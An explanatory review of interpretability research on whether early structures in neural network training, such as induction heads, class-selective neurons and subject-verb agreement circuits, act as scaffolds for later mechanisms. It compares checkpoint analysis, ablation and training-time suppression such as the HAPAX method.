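# Early Structures in Neural Network Training That Help Later Mechanisms Form and Then Fade

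## What it means for an early structure to help a later one

In neural network training, a *scaffold* is an internal structure that forms early, helps a later mechanism form, and then loses its original role. Scaffolds are hard to identify because a structure that forms early and then fades may have helped the later mechanism form, hindered it, or made no difference.

### Checkpoints, attention heads and two ways of learning

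A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. At each step, an algorithm runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a number that measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. To study this process, researchers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a *checkpoint*, is a complete network that they can run and analyze just like the finished one.

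Checkpoints can miss a short-lived structure if they are too far apart. Pythia, a family of language models often used in this research, has 154 checkpoints per model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists them as the untrained network, ten early checkpoints up to step 512, and one checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A structure that existed for only a few hundred steps around step 1,500 might not appear in any of them. To time one early event more precisely, Dahiya and Blondin also used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps.

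Most of the work concerns transformers, the design used in today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Attention heads* move information between positions. In a model that predicts the next token, a head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position up to and including the current one. Where a key matches the query well, the head gives that position a large attention weight and copies its value into the residual stream of the current position. A layer usually has several heads, and researchers can track each one through training or switch it off.

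A trained transformer can solve a task in two different ways. Suppose that during training one handwritten character always came with the label 24. When the network sees the character again, it can answer 24 from associations stored in its weights, which is *in-weights learning* (IWL). But if the input also contains another drawing of the same character with a label beside it, the network can use that label as its answer. This is *in-context learning* (ICL), which doesn't change the weights and works even if the label is new. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network uses stored associations to pick the right label, but only from the labels present in the input.

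Researchers also measure in-context learning in two ways, and the results do not always agree. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model completes a task correctly after seeing several worked examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, because a model that uses context well predicts the later token better. An early structure can matter a great deal for one measure and hardly at all for the other.

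### The induction circuit

Much of the research focuses on one small mechanism, the *induction circuit*, which completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely as the next token. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and also raises that token's score in the output (copying).

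In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) split the induction circuit's computation into five steps. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of characters and labels, such as A 0 B 1 A, where the correct output is 0, the label that came with A. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could not store the answers in its weights. On A 0 B 1 A, the circuit works as follows.

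1. At position 2, which holds the label 0, a head in layer 1 attends to the token just before it, A.
2. The head copies the identity of that token into position 2, which now carries both the label 0 and a record that A preceded it. Position 4 likewise comes to carry the label 1 and a record of B.
3. At position 5, a head in layer 2 takes its query from the current token, A, its keys from the records that layer 1 wrote, and its values from the labels.
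4. The query for A matches the key at position 2 and not the one at position 4, so the head attends to position 2.
5. The head copies the label found there, 0, to the output.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the previous-token head, and steps 3 to 5 make up the induction head. Neither head is likely to lower the loss much without the other. This is the usual explanation for why the loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops abruptly when the circuit forms.

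### Scaffold, competitor, by-product

An early structure is a *scaffold* if it helps a later mechanism form and then loses its original role. It is a *competitor* if it delays or weakens another mechanism that could do the same job. It is a *by-product* if it makes no difference to what forms later.

A scaffold helps a later structure form and then loses its role, and each of these claims needs its own evidence. The previous-token head comes before the induction head in the order of computation, and the induction head cannot work without it. Because the finished circuit still uses the previous-token head, it is a component, not a scaffold. Checkpoints can show that a structure lost its role but not that it helped, because many events in training follow one another without a causal link.

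In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of grammar in the language model BERT, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) borrow two more terms from evolutionary biology. A *spandrel* is a trait that arises as a side effect of some process yet looks crucial to performance; human chins and the enjoyment of music are possible examples. A *vestigial* structure, like the human tailbone, developed early and has since lost its use. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a vestigial structure in an experiment can still damage the network. Other parts may have grown around the structure, some generating information and others cancelling it, and the network then cannot easily recover from the removal.

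### Why ablating a finished network is not enough

The most common causal test in this field is *ablation*. Researchers switch off a component of a trained network, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and see what the network can no longer do. *Suppression* prevents or weakens a structure while the network is still learning. Researchers can do this by adding a penalty to the loss, holding a component at zero throughout training, or removing whatever in the data makes the structure useful.

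The two tests measure different things. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation only measures the effect of removing a unit from a network that developed with it, not whether the network needed to learn the unit's property. Ablation can therefore make a vestigial structure look indispensable because the rest of the network developed around it, or make a structure look irrelevant even though it helped a later one form.

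Redundancy also makes it harder to tell from ablation whether a head helped during training. In the two-layer transformers that Singh and colleagues studied in 2024, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some degree as induction heads. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percent, and ablating any other single head barely changed it. With only the strongest head left on, the network still reached about 98 percent, and several other heads also did well alone. The researchers then trained new networks with a single second-layer head active from the start. Every one of these learned the task to near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full network did. The extra heads were not needed to reach that accuracy, but they sped up learning, an effect that ablating the finished network could not have shown.

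Image classification offers the sharpest contrast between the two methods. Some units in such networks respond mainly to one class of image, say a breed of dog. Leavitt and Morcos measure this with a selectivity index,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where the first mean is the unit's average response to its favourite class and the other its average response to all remaining classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to a single class. Because it is differentiable, researchers can add it to the loss and push selectivity up or down during training.

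*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the class-selectivity index through 90 passes over the training data (epochs) in ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell back within the next few. Ablating the most selective units of these layers in the finished network did less harm than ablating units at random. But a strong penalty against selectivity from epoch 0 clearly lowered final accuracy, while the same penalty starting anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5 barely reduced it. Whatever the penalty disturbed therefore mattered only in the first epoch, which ablating the finished network could not show. The study measures final accuracy and does not identify a later mechanism that the selective units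 helped to build, so it supports an early role for them but does not show that they meet the full definition of a scaffold.

Research on language models has a similar gap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function vector (FV) heads*, whose output encodes the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Yet training checkpoints suggested that many FV heads had begun as induction heads. These findings are compatible because a model may need induction heads during training but not afterward. Yin and Steinhardt note that removing induction heads during training has yet to be tested.

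### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses predict different results when researchers intervene during training. Researchers can suppress the early structure from the start, suppress it only briefly, or supply it already formed. The table below gives the expected effect on the later mechanism in each case.

| The early structure is a | Suppressed from the start | Suppressed briefly, then released | Supplied ready-made |
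|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Comes late, weak or not at all | Comes late; stays weak or absent if the early structure can no longer form | Comes sooner |
| Competitor | Comes sooner or stronger | Gets a head start, which may or may not last | Comes later or weaker |
| By-product | No change | No change | No change |

Brief suppression is the most delicate of the three interventions because its outcome depends on whether the network can still build the structure once the suppression ends. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty on image networks after the first few epochs, the networks needed more than 20 further epochs to recover the lost accuracy. If accuracy had never recovered, the first epochs would have looked like a critical period, a window after which the damage is permanent.

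For the last column, researchers need a way to give a network something it has not learned. They can transplant weights from another run or checkpoint, or hold selected internal values at their correct settings throughout training, which Singh and colleagues (2024) call clamping. In a network with one working induction head, the abrupt fall in the loss took about 200,000 iterations when the network had to learn every step of the circuit, and about 75,000 when the researchers supplied the previous-token stage. When they supplied the whole matching operation, leaving only the copying of the label to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start, with no plateau.

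This matches the pattern in the scaffold row, but the previous-token head is not a scaffold, because the finished circuit still uses it. Supplying any structure that saves the network work will speed up learning, so a positive result in the last column also needs evidence that the structure later lost its role. A failure to speed up learning is only weak evidence against a scaffold, because the structure may have been supplied in a form that the rest of the network couldn't use.

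### One structure in more than one role

For a given later mechanism and stretch of training, a structure fits only one row of the table, but over a whole run it can help at one stage and compete at another. Chen and colleagues report both effects in BERT. Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training kept grammatical abilities from developing properly, while suppressing it only at the very beginning improved the model for a time. Singh and colleagues (2025) use the word "coopetition" for a related arrangement, in which two strategies share one layer of a network and compete for another. One of these strategies helps in-context learning emerge and later displaces it.

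Dahiya and Blondin found a different kind of reversal, and an especially clear one, in which an internal state that hurts a model's performance early in training later becomes essential to it. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models tend to predict "John" instead. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters scores the correct name above the wrong one on only 31.7 percent of prompts, well below the 50 percent expected by chance, even as its general text prediction keeps improving. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size, the average score of the correct name relative to the wrong one rose from −0.753 to +0.167. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered it from +3.790 to −0.336.

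Examining only the final network would not reveal this history. But the experiment intervenes on saved checkpoints, so it shows only how the state affected the model's answers at two points in training. Testing whether the early arrangement helped or hindered the formation of the later one requires an intervention during training.

### Three ways to be misled

*Incomplete suppression* can make a scaffold look like a by-product. If some of the early structure survives, it may be enough for the later mechanism to form on time. The structure may also survive in a form that the researchers' index does not detect. Leavitt and Morcos used a penalty that lowered the selectivity of single units, but the network could in principle have spread the same selectivity across combinations of units. They therefore searched for the most selective combination and found that its selectivity also fell as the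 penalty grew stronger. Copying in language models is harder to remove. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model without rewarding it for tokens that an induction circuit could predict. Copying dropped sharply, but some heads still showed prefix matching.

The opposite error is to mistake a by-product for a scaffold. This can happen through *collateral damage*, when an intervention disturbs more than its target and delays the later mechanism for reasons unrelated to the early structure. Şahin and colleagues had to exclude almost a third of all tokens from the loss, which might by itself have impaired the model. So they trained a comparison model that excluded equally many tokens at random, and it learned to copy about as well as an ordinary one. The image experiments are more open to this error. Ranadive and colleagues needed a strong penalty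 to get their effect, which almost vanished at a twentieth of the strength. They also found that raising selectivity in the first epochs did harm, and they conclude that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. It is also possible that a newly initialized network tolerates no strong extra pressure of any kind. Applying an equally strong penalty to an irrelevant property would help distinguish these explanations.

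Finally, there may be a *substitute route* to the same ability. A network deprived of one mechanism can often learn another that reaches the same score, and researchers who record only the score will conclude that the early structure made no difference. They can avoid this by looking for the later mechanism itself, as Şahin and colleagues did. In their model with reduced copying, FV heads still formed and still mattered for tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. These FV heads are a substitute route if the question is whether the ability requires induction heads. But if the question is whether FV heads grow out of induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt suspect, then they are the later mechanism, and their appearance when copying was reduced counts against the idea that they need a full set of induction heads first.

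## What saved checkpoints of language models show

The suspicion that FV heads develop from induction heads comes from saved checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 fully trained language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the seven Pythia models, they also tracked individual heads across eight checkpoints. Their findings about heads changing roles depend on how they scored each head.

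### From induction to function vectors

The *induction score* measures prefix matching. The researchers run the model on a sequence of 50 random tokens written twice in a row. For each token of the second copy, they take the attention weight that head $a$ places on the token that followed it in the first copy, and they add up these weights:

$$S_I(a,r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $r_i$ is a token in the first copy and $r'_i$ is the same token in the second. Dividing by the head's total attention puts the score between 0 and 1. The score, which the researchers average over 1,000 random sequences, does not measure copying.

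The *FV score* measures an effect on the model's answer. A prompt gives ten worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word to complete. The researchers record the head's average output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and run the model again with the head's output replaced by that average. The score is the resulting gain for the correct answer $y$:

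$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ the average output, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the model's score for $y$. A head with a high FV score carries enough information about the task to restore part of the right answer by itself.

In the Pythia models, the induction scores of the strongest heads rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000, then leveled off or fell slightly. FV scores began to rise at about step 16,000 and kept rising until the end of training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in new models built on a 3-billion-parameter design, so the order is not unique to Pythia.

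In fully trained models, few heads are both induction heads and FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 percent of heads on each score, and in seven of the 12 models no head was in both groups. Yet in most models the FV heads' induction scores were still at around the 90th to 95th percentile. This may be because many heads that ended as strong FV heads had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. These scores declined as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw heads change in the other direction, and heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

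That asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. Induction appears about 15,000 steps before the FV mechanism, so almost any head that changes between the two will go from induction to FV, whatever the reason.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. According to the *precursor conjecture*, induction heads are an early version of FV heads that helps the model learn the more effective mechanism and then loses its importance. This fits the head histories, the small effect of ablating induction heads in large finished models, and the position of FV heads in slightly deeper layers, where they may compute something more complex. Few-shot accuracy also starts to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising as FV heads develop. The main evidence against the conjecture is that some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, so an FV head doesn't have to begin as an induction head,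 although induction heads elsewhere in the network might still help it form.

The alternative is that an FV head does several things, including induction. Its induction score would then fall because its attention serves more purposes, even though the head can still do induction. This would explain why FV and induction scores remain correlated in finished models. Yin and Steinhardt object that few-shot accuracy drops substantially even when they ablate only FV heads without high induction scores, which should matter less if few-shot accuracy depended on heads that do both. But that ablation spared only heads in the top 2 percent for induction. It still removed typical FV heads, which are at the 90th to 95th percentile. Many of the removed heads may therefore have been doing some induction too, so the objection does not rule out the alternative.

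The pattern may also be a by-product. Heads in the middle layers may be easy to recruit for induction early in training and for FV work later, for unrelated reasons. Individual heads would then have the same histories, even if FV heads would have formed on time without any induction. Choosing between these explanations requires an experiment during training, such as the one by Şahin and colleagues.

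In one setting studied by Kapl and colleagues, later heads certainly derive from early ones. They trained a "grown" model that starts with four layers and reaches 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers, including their weights. Ten of the final model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network, both of which scored high before the first duplication. Six of the twelve strongest FV heads likewise descended from two ancestors. But this training procedure itself copies early heads into later layers. Ordinary training does not, and the early induction heads of an ordinary model are less likely to last.

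### Turnover among induction heads

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints per model in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token. Xu screened every head at each checkpoint, because tracing the final heads backward, as Yin and Steinhardt did, misses any head that was important early but not at the end. A head passed if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions.

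All three models could do induction early, but the set of heads that passed kept changing. Xu compares the first set with the final one by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.33 for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, the two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times. In Pythia 1B, a head absent from the early set ended at 113 times the baseline.

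These overlap figures are rough. The final circuits contain only three or four heads each, so one head changes the overlap considerably, and Xu got values from 0.2 to 0.5 with other thresholds. In OLMo 1B, all the early heads stayed, and the overlap is low because others joined them. Later heads therefore replaced early ones in two models, each trained once.

The checkpoints also begin late. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) report in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that induction heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, and Xu's selection for Pythia 1B jumps from 1.1 billion to 6.3 billion. What Xu calls the formation circuit may therefore already have gone through some turnover. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models and saved 30 checkpoints in the first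 billion tokens.

A head that stops passing the screen may still contribute, so Xu also ablated the heads that had stopped passing. In Pythia 1B, all of them had become *attention sinks*, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them lowered accuracy on artificial induction sequences by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but made no meaningful difference at the final one (a rise of 0.3 points).

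OLMoE's two strongest early heads instead became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than the token after it. One of them no longer showed any induction pattern, yet ablating it still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Xu concludes that it had moved to another step of the same computation. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the finished models get only 4 to 5 percent of these sequences right, and only OLMoE has heads that changed in this way.

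Yin and Steinhardt also followed Pythia 1B, and their account and Xu's may describe some of the same heads. Xu sorted heads into six attention patterns, which do not include function vectors. A head that attends to the first token on random sequences could still carry task information when the prompt contains worked examples. Xu's ablations show that the former induction heads no longer matter for induction on random tokens, but do not show whether they had become useful for something else.

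The attention heads a model relies on also change during training in much smaller models and for other skills. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia-14M tells apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the model's internal representations matched human judgments of relatedness, then disabled particular heads at every checkpoint and measured again. Disabling one head in layer 3 weakened the match more early in training, while disabling its neighbor weakened it more later. The researchers tentatively call this "passing the baton".

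The two heads don't do quite the same thing, so the handover suggested by the metaphor is not quite accurate. When Rivière and Trott put words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the early head still attended to "friendly", while the later head mostly attended to the token just before "lamb". There is no evidence in the record that the later head needed the earlier one. It may have become good enough at a simpler method that works when the adjective comes directly before the noun.

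Role switches among attention heads seem to be common. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) counted the active heads in a model as it learned facts, and the number rose from 113 to 423, or from about 11 to 41 percent of all heads. Many heads moved from inactive to specialized roles, and many moved back. With so many switches, some early heads will become important later ones by chance, so a few striking examples are not enough to show that the first role prepared the second.

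### An agreement circuit that shrinks and moves

The most detailed record concerns subject-verb agreement. In "The key to the cabinet is", the verb must agree with "key" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention heads and neurons responsible for this agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. *Neurons* here are the units in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes one position at a time.

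They start from the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are". It is positive for "The key to the cabinet" and negative for the paired sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". For any set of components $C$, they then compute two quantities:

$$Nec(C) = \frac{G_{key} - G_{avg}}{G_{key}}, \qquad Suff(C) = \frac{G_{key} - G_{swap}}{G_{key} - G_{keys}}$$

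$G_{avg}$ is the gap on the "key" sentence when the researchers set $C$ to its average activity. $G_{swap}$ is the gap when they give $C$ the values it has in the "keys" sentence. Necessity is 100 percent if averaging $C$ removes the preference for the right verb. Sufficiency is 100 percent if changing $C$ alone has as much effect as changing the noun.

Both models learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training. Pythia-1b got 99.0 percent of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end, and the remaining errors came from sentences in which the noun nearer the verb differs in number from the subject. The circuit changed a great deal while performance stayed fairly steady. The table shows how many neurons Yao and colleagues needed at the subject noun to reach 50 percent on both measures. It also shows the scores of the three main heads, where each score is the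 smaller of necessity and sufficiency. L15 H7 means layer 15, head 7.

| Training step | Neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The set of important neurons mostly shrank to a long-standing core. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remained in the final set. The main head, however, changed from L15 H7 to L13 H7, which is two layers earlier in the model. Yao and colleagues also found that, early on, the important neurons fed L15 H7 or read from it. Later, many worked partly through both heads, and by the end most worked mainly through L13 H7.

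The neuron counts are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only set sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them. The trend also depends on the threshold. At 70 percent instead of 50, the count for Pythia-1b rises again at the last checkpoint. The count can also fall because the remaining neurons have grown stronger, even if the neurons that drop out of the set still do what they did before. A shrinking set therefore means only that the effect is concentrated in fewer neurons.

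Across the ten runs of Pythia-410m, the drop in the number of neurons was more regular than the change of leading head. In the eight runs without training trouble, the number of neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The leading head changed between these checkpoints in six of the ten runs, and the new head was in an earlier layer, as in Pythia-1b, in only three of those six. The neuron set also shrank in the four runs where the leading head stayed the same, so a circuit can become compact without a change of leading head.

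Yao and colleagues hypothesize in their conclusion that the diffuse early circuit is a scaffold for the compact one. The overlap between early and late neurons makes this reasonable, because L13 H7 could use neurons that already carried the subject's number when it began to take part. But the same evidence is also consistent with L15 H7 having delayed L13 H7. While L15 H7 handled agreement well, a second route would have reduced the loss only slightly, so L13 H7 might have developed sooner without L15 H7. Suppressing L15 H7 from the start would help distinguish the two explanations.

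### Early features that stay

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use "scaffold" in nearly the opposite sense, for structures that form early and remain. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, including the untrained network. For each checkpoint and each of four layers, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites the residual stream as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is active on certain tokens. They treated two features at successive checkpoints as the same if their activity across tokens was similar enough.

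A feature counts as a *carrier* if it stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, of which 73 percent were already present at step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, of which 59 percent were. These percentages are partly a result of the definition, because a feature that appears after step 40,000 can be in at most three of these checkpoints and so cannot qualify.

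Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter by removing all of them at once. In Pythia-160M this raised the loss by 0.90 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). Removing a similar number of features with an equally broad reach but a shorter history raised it by 0.57, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference is clearer in Pythia-410M, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.52 and removing the comparison features raised it by 0.14. Features with a long history therefore seem to matter more for the model's performance, at least in the larger model.

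In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues split the carriers by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with a clear meaning, such as discourse markers or word endings, together raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Nearly all of the effect came from the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and other fragments that arise when software cuts text into bytes. A model that reads tokens may need these features, but they are an odd basis for its later knowledge.

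By the end of training, 64 percent of the active features in Pythia-160M were linked to a carrier, directly or through other features. Stecher and colleagues describe this as later features being recruited into a hierarchy. However, the links are based on which features are active on the same tokens, and a narrow feature will often be active where a broad one is, even if the broad one did not help it form. The researchers call their evidence correlational.

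Carriers keep their original role, so they are not scaffolds under the definitions used here. They may be early components of the finished network, like the previous-token head in the induction circuit. Each carrier is active on much the same tokens from step 1,000 onward, but the direction in which it writes to the residual stream changes for most of training. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the finished Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the carriers. A structure can therefore persist by one measure and change almost completely by another, so anyone claiming that an early structure stayed or faded has to say which measure they used.

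### Order and need

Checkpoints can show that a supposed scaffold was not necessary, if the later mechanism appears before it or in a run where the scaffold never formed. For example, some FV heads never go through an induction phase, which rules out the strictest version of the precursor conjecture. Checkpoints can also show that one structure formed before another, that two circuits share components, and that a head no longer matters for a task it once mattered for.

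Saved checkpoints can't establish that a later mechanism needs an earlier one in order to form. Networks tend to learn simple things before complex ones. Copying a repeated token is simpler than working out a task from ten examples, so induction would probably appear before function vectors even if the two were unrelated. More seeds would not remove the problem, because the same order of difficulty holds in every run. Ablation at more checkpoints would not remove it either, because ablation measures only what the network relies on at each checkpoint.

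Two of the ten Pythia-410m runs had sudden jumps in the loss late in training, which accidentally provided something closer to an experiment. In both runs, the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply again at that point. One run kept its ability to handle agreement and later formed another compact circuit, this one with 30 neurons, none of them among the 12 it had needed at step 50,000. The other lost much of the ability, relearned it, and still needed 255 neurons when training ended. The particular neurons in the early circuit were evidently replaceable. It is harder to say whether a diffuse stage has to come before a compact one, because a jump in the loss disturbs the whole network, not just the neurons used for agreement.

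## Removing the training signal for copying

Testing whether induction heads are precursors of FV heads requires a more targeted intervention than an accidental jump in the loss. It should keep induction heads from forming and change as little else as possible. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin et al., November 2025, revised October 2026) introduces such an intervention, called HAPAX after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

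The experiment concerns *abstractive* tasks, in which the answer does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot copy it. For example, the model has to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". In an *extractive* task, such as picking the first of three listed words, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

### Which tokens count toward the loss

A language model normally learns from every token in a text. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already occurred in the same context. Here is the rule applied to a short sequence, with each word treated as one token:

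| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | cat | sat | and | the | cat | sat | down |
| Counts? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The pair "the cat" occurs at positions 1 and 2 and again at 5 and 6, so the second "cat" does not count. The second "sat" does not count either, because "cat sat" has also occurred before. The second "the" counts even though the word is a repeat, because an induction head could not have predicted it from "and". The model still reads every token, and the loss is an average over the set $U$ of positions that count:

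$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual token after reading everything before it.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. At position 8, an induction head would predict "and", because "and" followed "sat" the first time, but the text continues with "down". At every position included in the loss, if the preceding token occurred earlier in the context, a different token followed it there. Copying therefore always gives the wrong prediction at the positions the model learns from.

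Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model in this way, along with an ordinary ("vanilla") model that started from the same random weights. They trained both with the Pythia settings on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. HAPAX left out 31.7 percent of the positions. A stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, also leaves out near-repeats. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the same direction), so a model could still learn to copy from one to the other. Thresholded-HAPAX treats tokens as equal if their similarity is above 0.3, which removes 52.5 percent of positions. The researchers also trained vanilla and HAPAX models with 2.8 billion parameters to check whether the results hold at a larger scale.

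They changed the training signal because their attempts to act on the heads directly had failed. The model kept learning to copy as long as copying lowered the loss. When they penalized prefix matching on artificial sequences, the model still copied in natural text. Penalizing it on the training text lowered the prefix-matching scores, but heads then attended one position away from the expected one, where the same information was available. A model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many induction heads as usual when they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3.

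### How far the suppression went

In the random repetition test, a model reads 25 random tokens, then the first 24 of them again, and has to predict the last one. Şahin and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 percent lower than the vanilla model's, and the stricter variant's was 89 percent lower. The HAPAX model also did worse on extractive tasks. In picking the first of three words, its accuracy was 19.1 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for the vanilla model.

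In the vanilla model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, and their scores spiked early in training and then declined. Only one head passed 80 percent in the HAPAX model, where scores rose gradually over 1,800 steps. As expected under a rule that makes copying always wrong, many of the HAPAX heads that still matched prefixes did not copy. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the matched token less likely, compared with two in the vanilla model.

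The random-masking control, which left out the same number of tokens but chose them at random, learned to copy normally. At step 5,000, the control and the vanilla model both scored between 93 and 94 percent on random repetition, 0.2 points apart, while the HAPAX model scored 13.3 percent. On ordinary validation text, the losses were 2.67 for the vanilla model, 2.70 for the control and 3.76 for HAPAX. Şahin and colleagues stopped the control run at step 5,000 to save computing time, so it covers the period when copying emerges but not the final results on abstractive tasks.

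Copying also seems to have partly recovered. The HAPAX model's accuracy on random repetition was about 86 percent below the vanilla model's at step 5,000 and 66 percent below it at the end of training. Near-repeats like the two forms of "National", which the basic rule still counts, may have provided some of the signal.

### Results on abstractive tasks

The researchers tested 34 abstractive tasks, eight of them word translation, with five worked examples in each prompt. They ran every task twice, once with standard prompts, which could include the correct answer among the examples, and once with prompts that never did. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the 1-billion-parameter models.

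| Task family | Vanilla, standard | HAPAX, standard | Vanilla, answer withheld | HAPAX, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter rules, e.g. capitalization (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, e.g. plurals (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge, e.g. capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
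| All tasks (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With standard prompts, the two models were close overall. HAPAX was ahead on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. With the answer withheld, it was ahead on 26 of 28.

The evaluations differ because some tasks have so few possible answers that a model can answer correctly by copying a label from the examples. One task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four answers. The vanilla model got 23.9 percent right with standard prompts and 0.0 percent with the answer withheld, so its correct answers came from copying labels rather than from knowledge of the musicians.

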